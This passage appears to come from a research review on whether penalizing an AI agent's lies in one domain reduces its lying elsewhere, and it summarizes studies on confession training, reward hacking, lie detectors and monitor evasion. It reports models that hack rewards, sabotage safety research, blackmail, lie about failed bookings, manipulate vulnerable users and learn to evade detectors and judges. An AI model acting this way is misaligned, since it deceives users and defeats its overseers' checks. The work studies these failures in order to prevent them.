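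The company might also hope to use a model's admissions to detect lies where it has no other check. In Anthropic's study, asking a model to classify its own statements gave an AUROC of 0.82, which is the probability that a random lie is rated more suspicious than a random truthful statement. Using a model fine-tuned for honesty as the classifier raised this only to 0.88. In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger test of models fine-tuned to say whether they had lied. On kinds of lie left out of the training, these models barely beat models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often did better. Training models to admit lies seems to carry over less consistently than the results on hidden objectives suggest.

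### Confessing more and lying as often

Suppose the agent lies to 40 of every 100 patients, and admission training gets it to confess 36 of those lies to an auditor. The confession rate has risen from 0 to 90%, but the agent still lies to 40 patients, so there is no spillover to insurance when spillover is measured by how often the agent lies.

In *Spilling the Beans*, training GPT-4.1 to admit falsehoods changed only its answers under interrogation. The model still carried out its hidden objectives and evaded an AI monitor about as often as before. The follow-up shows that such training can also make a model's first answers worse, since the training that produced the most disclosure also produced the most false answers.

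In one of OpenAI's experiments, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to grade both a model's answers and its confessions. The tasks fixed the number of words in each sentence, but the judge counted badly, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. As training went on, the model tricked the judge more often, but its confessions also became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

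*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona into an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and switches the adapter off while the model writes its main answer. Training the persona therefore cannot change that answer. Self-report fine-tuning and confession training adjust the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so they could affect those answers. Unlike OpenAI's beneficial-trait training, however, neither method rewards a more honest first answer.

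Disclosure could still reduce lying indirectly. If the agent's confessions revealed that it often invents claim deadlines, the company would know to build a check for deadlines next. If that check relied on insurance records, the company could penalize the lies without discouraging confession. This works only for misconduct that the request for a confession covers. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer honestly about what its developers ask and leave out what they didn't think to ask. For example, an agent that honestly reports whether it misstated a deadline may never mention the handling fee it made up.

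Some released models deny cheating when users question them, so a model that admits it would be an improvement. But if a model falsely tells a patient that the deadline for filing a claim has passed, a later confession helps the patient only if someone asks for it and passes it on while there is still time to file.

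## Experiments in which good conduct stayed within the trained domain

In the experiments where good conduct spread furthest, researchers had not deliberately rewarded bad conduct in the test domains. Several other research groups have trained models toward good conduct in one setting and bad conduct in another, and the models mostly behaved as trained in each. None of these groups used an honesty penalty, and few measured lying separately from other misconduct. Their results therefore mainly show whether models learn to split their conduct by setting when training favours it, and are only indirect evidence of what a penalty on lying would do.

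### Safety training on chat prompts

The Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examined reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The researchers told a model about some hacks, either in its prompt or through documents mixed into its training text, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those hacks worked. One hack ends the program before any test runs and still reports success. Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging AI safety research.

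The researchers then tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using ordinary chat prompts and rewarding helpful, harmless and honest answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model acts through tools instead of only answering.

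That 70% is the share of the earlier misalignment that remained, not a rate of misconduct. Even on the worst test, the chat training removed about 30% of the misalignment. Compared with complete removal in chat, that is a rough spillover ratio of 0.3. Some good conduct carried over, but far too little for anyone who wanted to use the model as an agent.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also got the same split when they reversed the order and did the safety training first. This makes it less likely that one stage had overwritten the other. They saw the split again when they fine-tuned a production version of Claude to imitate transcripts from the model that hacked.

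Adding agentic prompts to the safety training eliminated the misalignment. But the added prompts resembled the agentic tests, so the result shows that wider coverage works on the kind of task it adds, not whether the effect would carry over to other kinds. The equivalent in the customer-service example would be stopping lies about insurance by extending the penalty to insurance.

The same gap appeared in Anthropic's released models. *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that nearly all the alignment training for the Claude 4 models used chat data without tools. In a fictional scenario that gave the model a reason to blackmail an engineer, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic now believes that the behaviour came mainly from pretraining and that the chat training did not discourage it enough. When it ran a smaller version of its alignment training on a smaller model, agentic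 misalignment fell only slightly and then levelled off.

According to Anthropic, no reward for misconduct sustained the bad behaviour in this case. Good conduct can therefore fail to spread just because the new setting is too different from the training setting.

Part of that difference may be superficial. Anthropic added varied system prompts and tool definitions to training prompts that mostly contained a harmful request. The model never needed to use the tools. Mixing these prompts with the plain ones made models improve faster on the agentic tests, by a small but significant amount.

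The content of the examples mattered more. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very close to three agentic tests, keeping only the answers in which the model had behaved well. This lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the answers to include reasoning about values lowered it to 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, led to an equally low rate on the tests. It also improved results on a broader assessment, which training close to the tests had not done. A company that trains its agent only to give the right answers about refunds may therefore get less carry-over than one that also teaches it why those answers are right.

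*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports a weaker result from a different kind of training. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well in fictional scenarios, a second copy on documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behavior did best and the copy trained on bad behavior did worst. Those two copies scored about the same on most chat tests, and the average scores of all three did not differ significantly on the agentic tests. Training on documents about good conduct is very different from penalizing a model for lying, but the effect weakened as the tests became less similar to the training data,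 which is consistent with limited spillover.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, a 2026 paper with theory and experiments, argues that this failure is partly inherent in safety. Doing a task safely can be more complicated to learn than doing it at all, so an agent may learn to handle new tasks without learning to handle them safely. For example, an agent trained on refunds could work out how to process an insurance claim and still not know which disclosures a patient needs. Honesty may generalize more easily than safety in general because the rule "say what you believe" hardly changes between tasks, although the information an agent should volunteer does change.

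### Reproductions with open models

Because outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's training tasks or its model, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the first part of the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and competitive programming problems, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them under most settings. When the models' only information about the hacks came from documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

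The wider misconduct that followed varied greatly. The table shows the share of misaligned responses in runs where models had learned the hacks from documents.

| Run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
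| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

The rates in the two plain-question columns stay below 10%, while the rate for framing a colleague ranges from 15% to 65%. These models had received brief instruction tuning but no separate safety training on chat prompts, so some of the difference between how a model answers questions and how it acts may exist before anyone tries to fix it. The reproduction did not test chat-only safety training, so it provides no evidence for or against Anthropic's finding on such training.

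Golechha and colleagues also noticed that with stronger KL regularization, which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, models still hacked, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The researchers are cautious about this result because they compared only a few runs. If it holds up, KL regularization might do more to preserve the appearance of honest work than to preserve honest work.

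In 2026, other researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of hackable programming tasks. Both models became frequent reward hackers and also cheated on some new tasks, mostly ones similar to their training. But they showed even less broader misalignment than in the earlier work, with almost none in conversation or agentic tests. They seemed to have learned specific ways to cheat rather than a general tendency to misbehave. If an agent's lies are also separate learned behaviors, penalizing its lies about refunds would not stop it from lying about other things.

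### Poison in the fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a simple dataset of recipes in which only the topic separated good conduct from bad. Fish and seafood recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the dataset, and each contained something poisonous, such as a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves in a recipe for baked cod. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish. All the recipes had the same format.

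The test used eight questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck, and 4.3% of the time when the question added "in the maritime industry". The rate was also zero for a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip. The paper's main text gives a rate of zero for the ordinary questions, but its appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving misaligned answers to several of them even with 10% poisonous recipes.

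The bad conduct appeared mainly in contexts related to fish, but in those contexts it went well beyond poisoning. Similarly, an agent that earns reward for lying about insurance might become less trustworthy in other ways whenever a conversation turns to insurance.

In a second experiment, the good and bad examples had little in common. Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful chat with insecure code that the model supplied without warning. They asked the same kind of general questions with and without a coding prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

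| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the coding prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code, so a small share of good chat was enough to make the models look safe in chat. Increasing that share from 10% to 80% changed GPT-4o's answers under the coding prompt surprisingly little, and GPT-4.1's only somewhat more. A developer who saw clean chat results and added more good chat would be trying to fix chat behavior that the smaller share had already fixed.

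The split also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, and when bad security advice replaced insecure code. In that case, the trigger was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

Good examples worked much better when they came after the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of good chat. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the prompt and none from the original model. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. The researchers stress that the problem survived, and for a serious kind of misconduct even ten answers may be too many. But the mixture with 90% insecure code had given 25.0%, so chat examples that contained no coding prompt seem to have removed nearly all of the misconduct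 that the prompt had triggered.

Later chat training worked much better here than in Anthropic's study, where much of the misconduct remained. One likely reason is that the tests differed. The tests here put general questions in a coding template, so the chat training had covered something very similar. Anthropic's agentic tests differed from chat in substance as well as form. The two groups also taught the misconduct differently, one by imitation and the other by reward.

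The order of training may explain the contrast with the mixtures, in which bad examples kept reinforcing misconduct. If the customer-service company adds a refund penalty while still rewarding lies about insurance, its training resembles the mixtures. If it first stops rewarding those lies, the penalty is considerably more likely to carry over to insurance, although Anthropic's result suggests that this would depend on how different the two tasks are.

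### Permission to give false answers

Obvious Lies is the dataset in *Conditional misalignment* that comes closest to lying. It pairs 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers. Dubiński and colleagues used it to test inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that the bad behaviour is expected, so that training is less likely to teach the model that it is a bad one. Anthropic reported that this technique reduced the misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. In the Obvious Lies experiment, the training prompt described a model that answers trivia questions wrongly and is truthful and helpful about everything else.

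The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had written itself. When the training prompt was also present at test time, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When a similar prompt asked for right answers instead, none were. A copy trained on another model's wrong answers gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time with the original prompt. In DeepSeek-V3.1, also training on the reasoning behind the wrong answers lowered the share of misaligned answers to 3.1%.

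These percentages measure harmful or extreme answers to general questions, not lies. They show that training a model to give false answers on request can lead to other misconduct when a prompt makes the same request again. They don't show whether the model became more willing to deceive. It may not have been deceiving anyone in training either, since the training prompt asked for wrong answers.

The prompts that trigger misconduct could be hard to guess. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling the model malicious and evil. Its misconduct later reappeared under harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". A company therefore can't assume that telling its agent to be honest will bring out the honest behavior it learned.

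### Different conduct toward different users

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models a series of tasks that they could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattering a user's political views. Some of the models went on to tamper with the code that set their own reward, which they had never been trained to do. Retraining a model not to game the early tasks made this tampering less common but did not eliminate it, so the retraining partly carried over to an unseen domain. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the tampering was very rare even before retraining, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

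Later work has confirmed that gaming in one domain can encourage it in another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model only to game programming tasks and found that its sycophancy rose by 22.5%, although the training did not reward sycophancy.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of a therapy chatbot. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as going back to drugs. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

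Reward maximization predicts this policy but implies only a very small incentive for it. If the sensible majority of users are the covered domain, c is 0.98, and telling users apart earns (1 − c)g, or 2% of what a harmful answer gains with a vulnerable user. A policy that treated all users alike would have given them all good advice and lost almost no reward.

The training method probably helped the model find such a small advantage. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, explain that the method sampled 160 conversations in each round and trained only on the ten best and ten worst. At a rate of 2%, about three of the 160 would involve a vulnerable user. If all three earned top ratings, they could make up almost a third of the good examples. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't give rare strategies this boost.

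When Williams and colleagues replaced up to 75% of a therapy chatbot's training data with examples from standard safety datasets, the chatbot remained about as harmful to vulnerable users, but its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the manipulative model scored about the same as the original on those tests, even without the safety data.

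Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO on 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable, and they measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the other users. The experiment tested the earlier prediction that more capable models should show less spillover.

Two of their three settings fit the prediction. Larger models discriminated more when giving advice about risky actions (a rank correlation of 0.81 between size and the gap in treatment) and when discussing politics (0.72). In the therapy setting, the correlation reversed to −0.84. The researchers traced the reversal to cues in the prompts. Telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. When they also stated that some users were vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style, the results were close to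 those from the therapy setting. Larger models seem to be better at detecting both reasons for caution and signs in a user's writing that flattery will work.

Size alone did not keep models from becoming harmful. Two models with 7 billion parameters but without instruction and safety training became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training makes harmful answers too rare for GRPO to sample and reinforce. If so, this would help a company whose agent starts out honest about insurance.

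### Where the training signal changes

The models in these experiments seem to have changed their behaviour between cases that training rewarded differently, and generalized across other differences. The therapy chatbot treated vulnerable users differently because the reward for encouragement depended on who was asking. But Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour learned on one topic, such as theft, consistently carried over to others, such as drug use. In the recipe data, the training signal changed between fish and everything else, and most of the models' misconduct followed roughly the same boundary.

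OpenAI's researchers did not deliberately create such a boundary in their beneficial-trait experiments, which is probably the main reason the two groups of studies seem to disagree. In the terms used for honesty penalties, the fish recipes, insecure code and vulnerable users resemble unpenalized domains, while OpenAI's test domains were mostly closer to unseen ones.

Rewards for misconduct in agentic tasks can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 4's chat training failed to carry over to those tasks without any known reward of that kind. Some training on conversations does carry over to other tasks. OpenAI's model trained on health conversations cheated less on impossible programming tasks. Its reward favoured good conduct in difficult situations with competing interests, whereas the prompts in Claude's older training mostly contained plainly harmful requests. Training a model to resist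 temptation may carry over better than training it to refuse requests, but nobody has compared the two directly.

### Misconduct as a stand-in for lying

One of the settings Williams and colleagues used involves plain lies. A booking assistant tried to reserve a ticket, its tool returned an error, and the user couldn't see what had happened. Simulated users rated the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. All the simulated users in this setting rewarded the lie, so the experiment can't show whether honesty with some users would have spread to others.

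Some evidence suggests that general misconduct and lying go together. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data also became dishonest under pressure, making statements that contradicted what they appeared to believe. Mixing as little as 1% harmful examples into ordinary training data was enough to produce dishonest behaviour. Framing a colleague, the most common misconduct in the UK reproduction, would also normally require deceiving someone.

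Penalizing reward hacking may improve a model's honesty less than encouraging hacking harms it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes changing a model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to hack. Pushing the model toward hacking made it less honest and increased its lies, while pushing it away from hacking made it more honest, but by a smaller amount. OpenAI also found that scores on different alignment tests are only weakly related, which is another reason not to assume that a model that misbehaves less also lies less.

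A model can also mislead people without lying. When Williams and colleagues had their manipulative therapy model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. If the model believed this, its advice was dangerous but sincere, and even a perfect honesty penalty would not have penalized it. If the reasoning was a cover story, the advice was a lie. The researchers could not tell which, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

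## Experiments that vary the penalty's weight and the detector's reach

Few experiments deduct reward for lying itself. Those that do usually rely on a lie detector, so the penalty covers only the lies that the detector recognizes. In the customer-service example, the company chose to cover refunds and leave out insurance. With a detector, even lies told while handling a refund go unpenalized if the detector always misses them, so they form an uncovered domain inside the covered one.

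### Lies the detector would have missed

Cundy and Gleave trained models on DolusChat, their dataset of about 65,000 invented conversations. In one of them, an assistant for a smartphone app has a log showing that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that app usage rose by 12%. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the information in the prompt, so classifying it mostly doesn't require knowing what the model believes.

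Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lied in about 22% of its answers before any of this training. The GRPO runs first trained a separate reward model to predict which answers the labellers would prefer, then trained the main model on its own answers using the reward model's scores. In the DPO runs, the main model learned directly from the prepared pairs of answers, without generating answers of its own during training. The table shows three of the trained models.

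| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The model in the top row ended up evading the detector it had trained with, which missed nearly all its lies. The other two models became mostly honest.

With GRPO, the lying rate fell abruptly as the detector caught more lies. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the work from the research group FAR.AI, reports a lying rate above 85% when the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies, and below 25% when it caught more than 80%. Models trained with DPO lied about half as often on average, and their rate changed gradually. Cundy and Gleave think DPO gave the model too little opportunity to discover which lies would succeed.

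The honest GRPO model is the surprising one because it learned to avoid not only the lies the detector caught but also those it would have missed, even though uncaught lies still earned the most reward. This is a kind of spillover, though within a single set of tasks.

Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that uncaught lies became too rare for the reward model to learn what set them apart. They checked this with a more precise reward model, which predicted whether an answer was true, a caught lie or an uncaught lie. It identified almost no uncaught lies when the detector caught nearly everything, but about 55% of them at a detection rate of 70%. Training with it also generally produced more lying than training with the original reward model at the same detection rate. So honesty spread when the reward model could not distinguish rewarded lies from penalized ones, but not when it could. The explanation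 may be incomplete, because as the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, lying rose from about 25% to 90%, while the share of uncaught lies that the reward model identified rose only from 35% to 55%.

This is only limited encouragement for the company. A refund and an insurance claim differ in almost everything, whereas wording may be the only difference between two lies about the same refund. If honesty stops spreading once caught lies can be distinguished from uncaught ones during training, a difference as obvious as the topic should hinder it even more.

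In *Avoiding AI Deception*, raising the strength of KL regularization (β) from 0 to 0.5 also reduced lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25% when the detector caught about 68% of lies. β mattered much less when the detector caught about 90%, and it had no clear effect in the DPO runs.

The formula for KL-regularized training suggests why. Suppose the model starts with one uncaught lie for every hundred truthful answers, and that such a lie gets 1 more reward than the truth. At β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies that ratio by e², or about 7, leaving roughly seven uncaught lies per hundred truthful answers. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and truthful answers almost disappear. The starting ratio is invented, and Cundy and Gleave's reward model had its own scale, so their results needn't match these figures. But the calculation shows how a modest change in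 β can determine whether lies stay rare. The outcome also depends on starting from an honest model, and Cundy and Gleave measured drift from a fine-tuned model that seldom lied.

A cheaper scheme, in which every flagged answer lost reward without human review, worked about as well at detection rates between 80% and 90%. Above 90%, lying seemed to increase again as false alarms became common, although these results are preliminary.

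All these runs tested the models on new conversations from the same dataset, so they measured honesty only in the covered domain. Cundy and Gleave list the lack of any shift between training and test data as a limitation.

### Random misses and systematic ones

The company could instead send randomly chosen answers to expert reviewers, without using a detector. Cundy and Gleave compare the two approaches for the same number of expert reviews. In their example, half the answers are lies, and the detector catches 80% of them and flags 1% of truthful answers. This requires 54,600 expert reviews for 120,000 answers. By their formulas, the average reward for a lie is −0.4 with the detector and about 0.6 with random checks. Both are below the reward of 1 for a truthful answer, so both approaches should favour honesty. The detector has a clearer advantage when lies are rare, because most randomly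 checked answers would then be truthful.

These averages assume that the model can't learn which lies are safe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested how much that assumption matters, although they penalized reward hacking rather than lying. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could get full reward by replacing the tests that judged its code. They ran each version ten times because hacking emerged at different points in different runs.

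They penalized the hack with two real detectors, one that read the model's activations and one that was a larger language model acting as a judge. They also simulated detectors by flipping a random share of the correct labels, which left no pattern of errors for a model to learn. Most runs with the real detectors still ended in hacking. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that were at least as accurate before training.

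The kind of cases a detector misses can therefore matter more than the number. A company whose checker misses refund lies at random is in a much better position than one whose checker always misses lies about handling fees, even if both checkers catch 80% of lies.

Detector accuracy measured before training was also a poor guide to accuracy during training. In another of Wong and colleagues' tasks, the model wrote short biographies and earned more reward for including more facts, so it made facts up. The detector that read activations caught 68% of bad cases in the data it had learned from, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to hack the reward. The penalty's effective coverage therefore fell by more than half, even though the rule stayed the same.

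Learning to evade one judge can also help a model evade others. In three of the programming runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Three other judges, not used in training, lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on the same answers. If an agent learned to get lies about refunds past one judge, and then did the same with lies about insurance, a company that measured spillover with a similar judge could record less lying in both domains even though the agent lied as often as before. To detect this, the company would need to check each claim against the facts.

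### How much a heavier penalty helps

Cundy and Gleave kept the rewards fixed. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (February 2026), Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues varied the penalty weight and the strength of KL regularization. Their models solved programming tasks in which a model could earn reward by passing off code written to fit the tests as a real solution. The detectors had learned from other data to recognize deception. Some runs ended in honest policies and others in deceptive ones that evaded the detector. Honest policies appeared when the penalty and KL regularization were both strong enough.

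That combination makes sense because the deduction discourages only caught lies, while the KL term can also limit uncaught ones. Wong and colleagues disagree with the *Atlas* on one point. They report that an ordinary penalty was enough to produce a form of evasion that the *Atlas* had not traced to penalties.

Wong and colleagues set the penalty at half, one or two times the reward for a correct program. Penalties reduced hacking only when they were heavy enough and the detector fired often enough.

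The reward scheme largely explains why the half-sized penalty failed. A successful hack earned 3.5, made up of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for valid code. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began to rise sharply, so it earned about 1.55 on average. The half-sized penalty subtracted 1.5, so a caught hack still earned 2.0, more than the average honest attempt. The table shows the same calculation for the other weights, ignoring false alarms.

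| Deduction, relative to the reward for a correct program | Reward for a caught hack | Detection rate needed to make honest attempts pay better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | impossible, even at 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 2 | −2.5 | 33% |

A heavier penalty can thus make up for a low detection rate, as the earlier thresholds for λ imply, as long as the detector has some chance of catching every kind of hack. The weight mattered even though Wong and colleagues used standard GRPO, which can cancel its effect. One likely reason is that the weight determined how a caught hack ranked within its group. A caught hack scored above a failed honest attempt at half weight and below one at double weight.

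Too heavy a penalty could also make training break down. Wong and colleagues tested a version in which the deduction grew with the detector's score, and at double weight the model gave only incorrect answers in 40% of runs.

To improve the results on their other tasks, Wong and colleagues left the weight alone but made the detectors more sensitive, chose a more capable judge and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. In the biography task, the improved judge eliminated the excess of made-up facts, while the original judge had made no difference. In a medical task, where the model had learned to agree with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis, the improved judge reduced this agreement to the level of a model trained without any reward for agreeing. Both tasks come closer to testing honesty than the programming task does, but they did not check whether the model knew that its statements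 were false.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model of cheating and detection to show that a larger penalty stops a hidden form of cheating only if the monitor flags that cheating more often than it flags honest work. If a detector responds to an unfamiliar lie exactly as it responds to the truth, raising λ increases the penalty on both equally.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

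The company might try to get around this limit by training a detector on refund lies, where it knows the facts, and applying it to insurance. The penalty would then cover insurance too, so the result would depend on how well the detector generalizes, which is a separate question from whether the agent's honesty generalizes.

Researchers asked a similar question about reward models before lie detectors were common. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, trained reward models to recognize the better of two answers in one domain and tested them in another, for 69 pairs of domains. A model trained only on Python programming picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. But tests designed to expose particular mistakes showed that it had not learned to judge whether an answer followed instructions. Reward models often rated common human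 misconceptions above the truth, and they favored disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobedience. The study used LLaMA models with up to 30 billion parameters, which are very weak by current standards, but its warning about training still applies. A reward model that generalizes well on average can fail if the model it trains finds the exceptions.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests lie detectors on several kinds of lie told by open models. Existing detectors consistently failed on some of these kinds, especially where the transcript alone did not show that the model was lying. Cooney and colleagues note that two well-known types of detector did little better than chance in many settings.

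One possible reason was that the detectors had learned from lies that researchers wrote, which may differ from the lies that models tell. In August 2026, Anthropic tested this explanation on models fine-tuned to say whether they had lied. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess program faced deletion if it played too well. In another, a drug company's spokesperson had reason to blame a recall on packaging instead of contamination.

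They then trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family on half the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but leveled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others. Training on more kinds of lie together did not help.

Detection carried over better between tasks that were similar on the surface. Detectors trained on one form of flattery recognized other forms reasonably well, and training on one way of falsely claiming inability helped with deliberately bad chess. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. By this pattern, a detector trained on invented refund deadlines might recognize an invented claim deadline but miss a false account of what a doctor's letter said.

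Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found an even larger gap with detectors that read activations. They used data from Liars' Bench to train detectors for four open models on lies the models were prompted to tell. The average AUROC was 0.99 on new lies of that kind and 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which the model gives a different answer under pressure than it normally would, the AUROC fell to about 0.5 for two of the models. Training the detectors on more examples slightly reduced their average performance on the other kinds of lies, perhaps because it made them more specialized.

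These scores allow a rough estimate of how large a penalty must be. Suppose the company accepts false alarms on 5% of truthful answers, and the detector's scores for lies and for truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width. If a lie gains 1 in task reward, truthful answers earn more on average only when the deduction exceeds 1 divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, that is, 1 / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

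| AUROC | Lies caught at 5% false alarms | Smallest penalty weight that deters lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 75% | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 24% | 5.1 |
| 0.70 | 18% | 7.5 |
| 0.67 | 15% | 9.7 |
| 0.50 | 5% | none |

A weight that easily deters familiar lies can therefore be several times too small for unfamiliar ones. Raising it to 9.7 would lower the average reward for truthful answers by almost 0.5. The table's figures are also optimistic, since they rely on every lie of a given kind being equally likely to be caught and on the model not adapting to the detector.

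Detectors also have trouble with lies that a model has been trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on models prompted to lie and on models fine-tuned to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of truthful answers that a detector classifies correctly. For the three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning, median scores fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones, where 0.50 is chance. The fourth, a judge that did read the reasoning, scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed what the model believed. An agent that learns to lie because lying earns reward probably resembles the fine-tuned models more than the prompted ones, although Cooney and colleagues caution that lies can arise in other ways.

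Published detection rates can also be too high. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code for one widely cited detector set its threshold incorrectly. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate dropped from at least 96% to 73%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a drop of that size could be the difference between an honest model and a deceptive one.

Some of the apparent failures may come from bad labels. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check, and they suspect that some of the remaining "lies" are confusion or role-play. Cooney and colleagues found unreliable labels in tests that pressured models with harmful requests, the type of setting where Goyal and colleagues' detectors did worst. But different kinds of detector do worse on unfamiliar lies, and this happens in several datasets, so labelling errors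 probably don't explain all of the drop.

None of this shows that a penalized model would keep telling lies that its detector can't recognize. Cundy and Gleave's honest model gave up lies that the detector would have missed. But Hopkins and colleagues' detectors were also language models, and training on several kinds of lie did not teach them a concept of lying that they could apply elsewhere. A penalty on a few kinds of lie may likewise fail to teach an agent a general rule against lying.

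### Coverage and weight together

Reward maximization predicts that a heavier penalty can make up for missing coverage only if the policy doesn't tell covered and uncovered cases apart. The experiments support this reasoning for different lies on the same task. Honesty extended to uncaught lies when the reward model couldn't identify them, and random errors did less harm than systematic ones. Hochberg's model gives a similar result for tasks: an agent that can't tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones cheats on all of them or none, while one that can may cheat only on the unsolvable ones.

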